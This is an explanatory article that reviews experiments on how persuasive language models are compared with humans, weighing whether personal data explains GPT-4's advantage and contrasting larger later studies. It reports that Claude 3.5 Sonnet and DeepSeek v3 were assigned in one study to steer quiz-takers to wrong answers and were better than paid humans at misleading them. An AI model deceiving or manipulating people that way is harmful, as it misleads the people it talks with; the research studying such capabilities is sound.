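Salvi's experiment supports the claim that GPT-4 with personal data was more persuasive than the average human opponent. Testing whether the data gave GPT-4 its advantage requires comparing GPT-4 with and without the data, because personalized GPT-4 differs from a human opponent both in being a language model and in having six facts about the participant.

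### Personalized against plain GPT-4

Personalized GPT-4 differed significantly from the baseline and plain GPT-4 did not. This alone is poor evidence that the data helped, since two nearly equal estimates can fall on either side of the 0.05 threshold. Salvi and colleagues also made the direct comparison, and personalized GPT-4 was still significantly more persuasive (p = 0.04). They give no effect size for it, but one follows from the two odds ratios against the baseline:

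$$\frac{1.817}{1.213} \approx 1.50$$

The odds of participants ending in closer agreement with GPT-4 were therefore about 50% higher when it had their personal data. In the earlier worked example, personalized GPT-4 won over 13 more people in 100 than a human opponent did. On these estimates, personalization accounts for 9 of those 13.

The estimate is very uncertain. A p-value of 0.04 implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly +2% to +120%. By the same calculation, an estimated difference below about 47% would not have been statistically significant in an experiment of this size. If the true effect were 10% or 20%, the experiment could have produced a significant result only by greatly overestimating it.

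A second analysis in the working paper supports the same conclusion. Compared with the baseline, personalized GPT-4 raised the odds that participants changed their rating in either direction by about 52% (p = 0.04), while plain GPT-4 raised them by only 3% (p = 0.90). But this analysis uses the same participants, so it adds little evidence. Dolan reports that personalized GPT-4 was significantly more persuasive than any other opponent in the journal version, but this result adds little for the same reason.

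Salvi and colleagues also conclude that GPT-4 used the data "far more effectively than humans". Access to the data multiplied GPT-4's odds by 1.50 and the human debaters' odds by 0.83. By a rough calculation from the published intervals, the difference between those effects is only just significant, again with p at about 0.04.

A bigger problem is that the two prompts differed in their instructions as well as in the personal data. The plain prompt gave GPT-4 a side to argue and an instruction to be concise. Only the personalized prompt included an instruction to write arguments more likely to "persuade and convince" its opponent. That instruction might have made GPT-4 more persuasive even if the personal data didn't help.

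A simple control could separate the effect of the personal data from the effect of the instruction to use it. GPT-4 would receive the full personalized prompt, but with another participant's answers. If GPT-4 persuades people better with their own details than with a stranger's, the data matter. If it does equally well with both, the instruction probably explains the advantage of personalization.

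### The same style, perhaps different arguments

Salvi and colleagues looked for signs of personalization in the debates. They used LIWC-22, a program that counts words in categories such as pronouns and emotions and scores texts for traits such as analytical thinking. GPT-4 wrote more analytically than the human debaters, who used "I" and "you" more and wrote longer texts that were easier to read. Some of these differences come from GPT-4's instructions. Using a second tool, which classifies the social side of language, the researchers found that GPT-4 relied more on factual knowledge, while humans appealed more to similarity, trust and fun.

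In the LIWC analysis, GPT-4's style was much the same with and without the six personal facts, and so was the humans'.

In his interview with Dolan, Salvi attributed the advantage to "what it chose to argue" rather than how GPT-4 argued. He gave the example of universal basic income, a regular government payment to every citizen. GPT-4 presented it to Republicans as a tool for economic growth and innovation, and to Democrats as a way to reduce inequality.

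This is plausible, since counting words would hardly distinguish those two arguments. But the style would likely also stay the same if the data had little effect on GPT-4's writing. The example illustrates what tailoring looks like, but it does not show that the tailoring persuaded anyone. Only about five people debated basic income with personalized GPT-4, and the working paper lists it among the high-strength topics, where the journal version found no significant advantage.

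Researchers could test the explanation by having raters label the arguments in each debate without knowing the condition or the participant's party. If Salvi is right, personalized GPT-4's arguments should vary with party more than plain GPT-4's do. That result would show only that GPT-4 chose different arguments. To find out whether the choice affected persuasion, researchers would have to assign the arguments at random, so that some Republicans got the case about growth and others the case about inequality.

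### A much larger test of personalization

In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (*Science*, 2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues reported three experiments in which a total of 76,977 British adults talked with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with a set of statements, before and after a conversation that lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers measured persuasion against a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

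They tried personalization in three ways:

- They added the participant's initial rating, and the participant's own explanation of it, to the model's prompt.
- They trained models on earlier conversations that came with this information and nine demographic and political details.
- They trained a second model, called a reward model, to use all of this information to pick the most persuasive of several candidate replies.

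On average, personalization added 0.43 points (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64) to an effect of 8.5 points, an increase of about 5%. No method added more than one point in any of the experiments. Other changes did much more:

| Change | Gain in points |
| --- | --- |
| Personalization, average of all methods | 0.43 |
| Ten times as much computing power in a model's initial training | 1.59 |
| A prompt that asks for facts and evidence, compared with "Be as persuasive as you can" | 2.29 |
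| A reward model that picks the most persuasive reply (open-source models) | 2.32 |
| A newer release of GPT-4o, compared with an older one | 3.50 |

The last two rows show the effects of post-training, the further training that shapes a model's behaviour after it has learned from a large body of text. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the most persuasive models and prompts also tended to produce the largest number of fact-checkable claims. Each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion, so the effect of personalization was about the same size as the increase associated with one or two more claims per conversation.

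Personalization can work only if different people respond to different arguments. The researchers interpret their result as support for theories that people differ little in which arguments persuade them. According to these theories, an argument that works well on Republicans tends to work well on Democrats too. If these theories are right, even a perfect profile would be of limited use for persuading someone.

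### Whether the two results conflict

These experiments compared AI only with AI, so they cannot contradict Salvi's finding that personalized GPT-4 out-persuaded humans. They do bear on whether the personal data made the difference, and their estimate of its effect is much smaller than Salvi's. If people's ratings had a standard deviation of about 25 points, a gain of 0.43 points corresponds to roughly 3% higher odds, compared with about 50% in Salvi's study. But Salvi's interval is so wide that 3% sits right at its lower edge, so the two results are just about compatible.

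The difference could also be real, because the tasks were not alike. Salvi's GPT-4 wrote its opening, one or two sentences long, before it had seen anything from its opponent. Choosing the right argument matters more when there is room for only one. The models in the *Science* experiments could make many arguments and learn what people cared about from their replies, so a profile gave them less new information. On the other hand, the participants' own reasons for their views seem more useful to a persuader than age or employment status, and they still added very little.

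The larger study is the better guide to how much personalization usually adds, because its estimate is precise and covers hundreds of issues and several methods. Salvi's estimate comes from 300 participants, is barely statistically significant, and doesn't separate the effect of the personal data from the effect of an instruction to persuade. Personalization may still add more in very short debates, but testing that would require another experiment with more people.

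### What the meta-analysis adds

The claim that AI can out-persuade people has fared much better since, although one meta-analysis appears to contradict it. In December 2025, Hölbling and colleagues pooled seven studies with 17,422 participants and found practically no average difference between language models and humans (0.02 standard deviations, p = 0.53).

Salvi's study is one of the seven and supplies two of the twelve estimates, one with personalization and one without. They cite the journal version, but the choice of version should hardly matter, since both versions seem to use the same debates for these comparisons. Their table lists 300 participants for each estimate, while the working paper has 450 scored participants in each comparison. The 300 may be the number of debates.

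Seven of the twelve estimates in the average come from single messages, and five come from models of the GPT-3 generation, so an average near zero is weak evidence of how a newer model performs in conversation. It is even weaker evidence about personalization, because Salvi's was the only one of the seven studies to use it. Hölbling and colleagues suggest that personalization probably explains one unusually large effect from a small study, but a single estimate cannot establish that.

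### Stronger human opponents, and no personal data

Salvi's human debaters had no financial reason to be persuasive. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid human persuaders for success. Participants earned money for correct answers on a ten-question quiz with two choices per question. Either a human or Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried to steer them towards a right or wrong answer. Participants followed Claude 67.5% of the time and the paid humans 59.9% of the time. Claude's lead was larger when it argued for a wrong answer (45.7% against 35.4%) than for a right one (88.6% against 85.1%).

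Claude's lead also shrank during the quiz. It was about 13 points on the first question and fell by roughly one point with each further question. Another model, DeepSeek v3, had no significant overall advantage over the same human persuaders (62.6% against 59.3%, p = 0.07), though it was better at misleading people. The DeepSeek comparison is weaker evidence because the humans came from the earlier experiment and the researchers did not randomize participants between the two experiments.

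Language models are well suited to factual quizzes, and people care less about a trivia answer than about their view of the death penalty. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, returned to political opinions and recruited much better human persuaders. They ran 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people, using models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. In the first three of four experiments, participants rated British policy proposals from 0 to 100 before and after a text chat, without being told whether their partner was human.

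| Human persuaders | Preparation | AI's lead in points (95% confidence interval) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 132 ordinary participants | None | 8.2 (6.7 to 9.7) |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | About 13 earlier conversations | 5.6 (4.1 to 7.1) |
| 56 elite debaters, including four world champions | 8 hours of paid research, and a say in the choice of issues | 4.6 (3.1 to 6.1) |
| 19 professional canvassers | A week's notice of the issues | 5.9 (4.3 to 7.5) |

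Everyone except the ordinary participants competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The researchers then gave 43 of the debaters about eight hours with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. The debaters improved by one point, which was not significant, and the AI still led by 4.1 points. In the fourth experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 and a group of canvassers asked people to give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, a charity for which the canvassers' firm had raised money for years. Claude raised about 15 pence more per person than the canvassers.

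Hackenburg and colleagues also tested whether the effects lasted, which Salvi's study did not. After five to ten months, AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was not statistically detectable. AI's effect was still 1.5 points larger. They detected no effect on donations after about four and a half months.

None of these experiments tested personalization, so AI can beat skilled people without a profile of its audience. Hackenburg and colleagues attribute its lead mostly to volume. The AI models wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the elite debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly human length and speed, its fact-checkable claims fell from about 37 to 12 per conversation, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared (0.0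 points, interval −1.7 to +1.6).

This may help explain why plain GPT-4, which wrote less than its human opponents, did not clearly beat them in Salvi's debates. But brevity is probably not the whole explanation, because the slowed-down AI of 2026 still matched coached debaters, who were about five points more persuasive than ordinary participants. Salvi's GPT-4 was also an older model, and the plain version was not instructed to persuade anyone.
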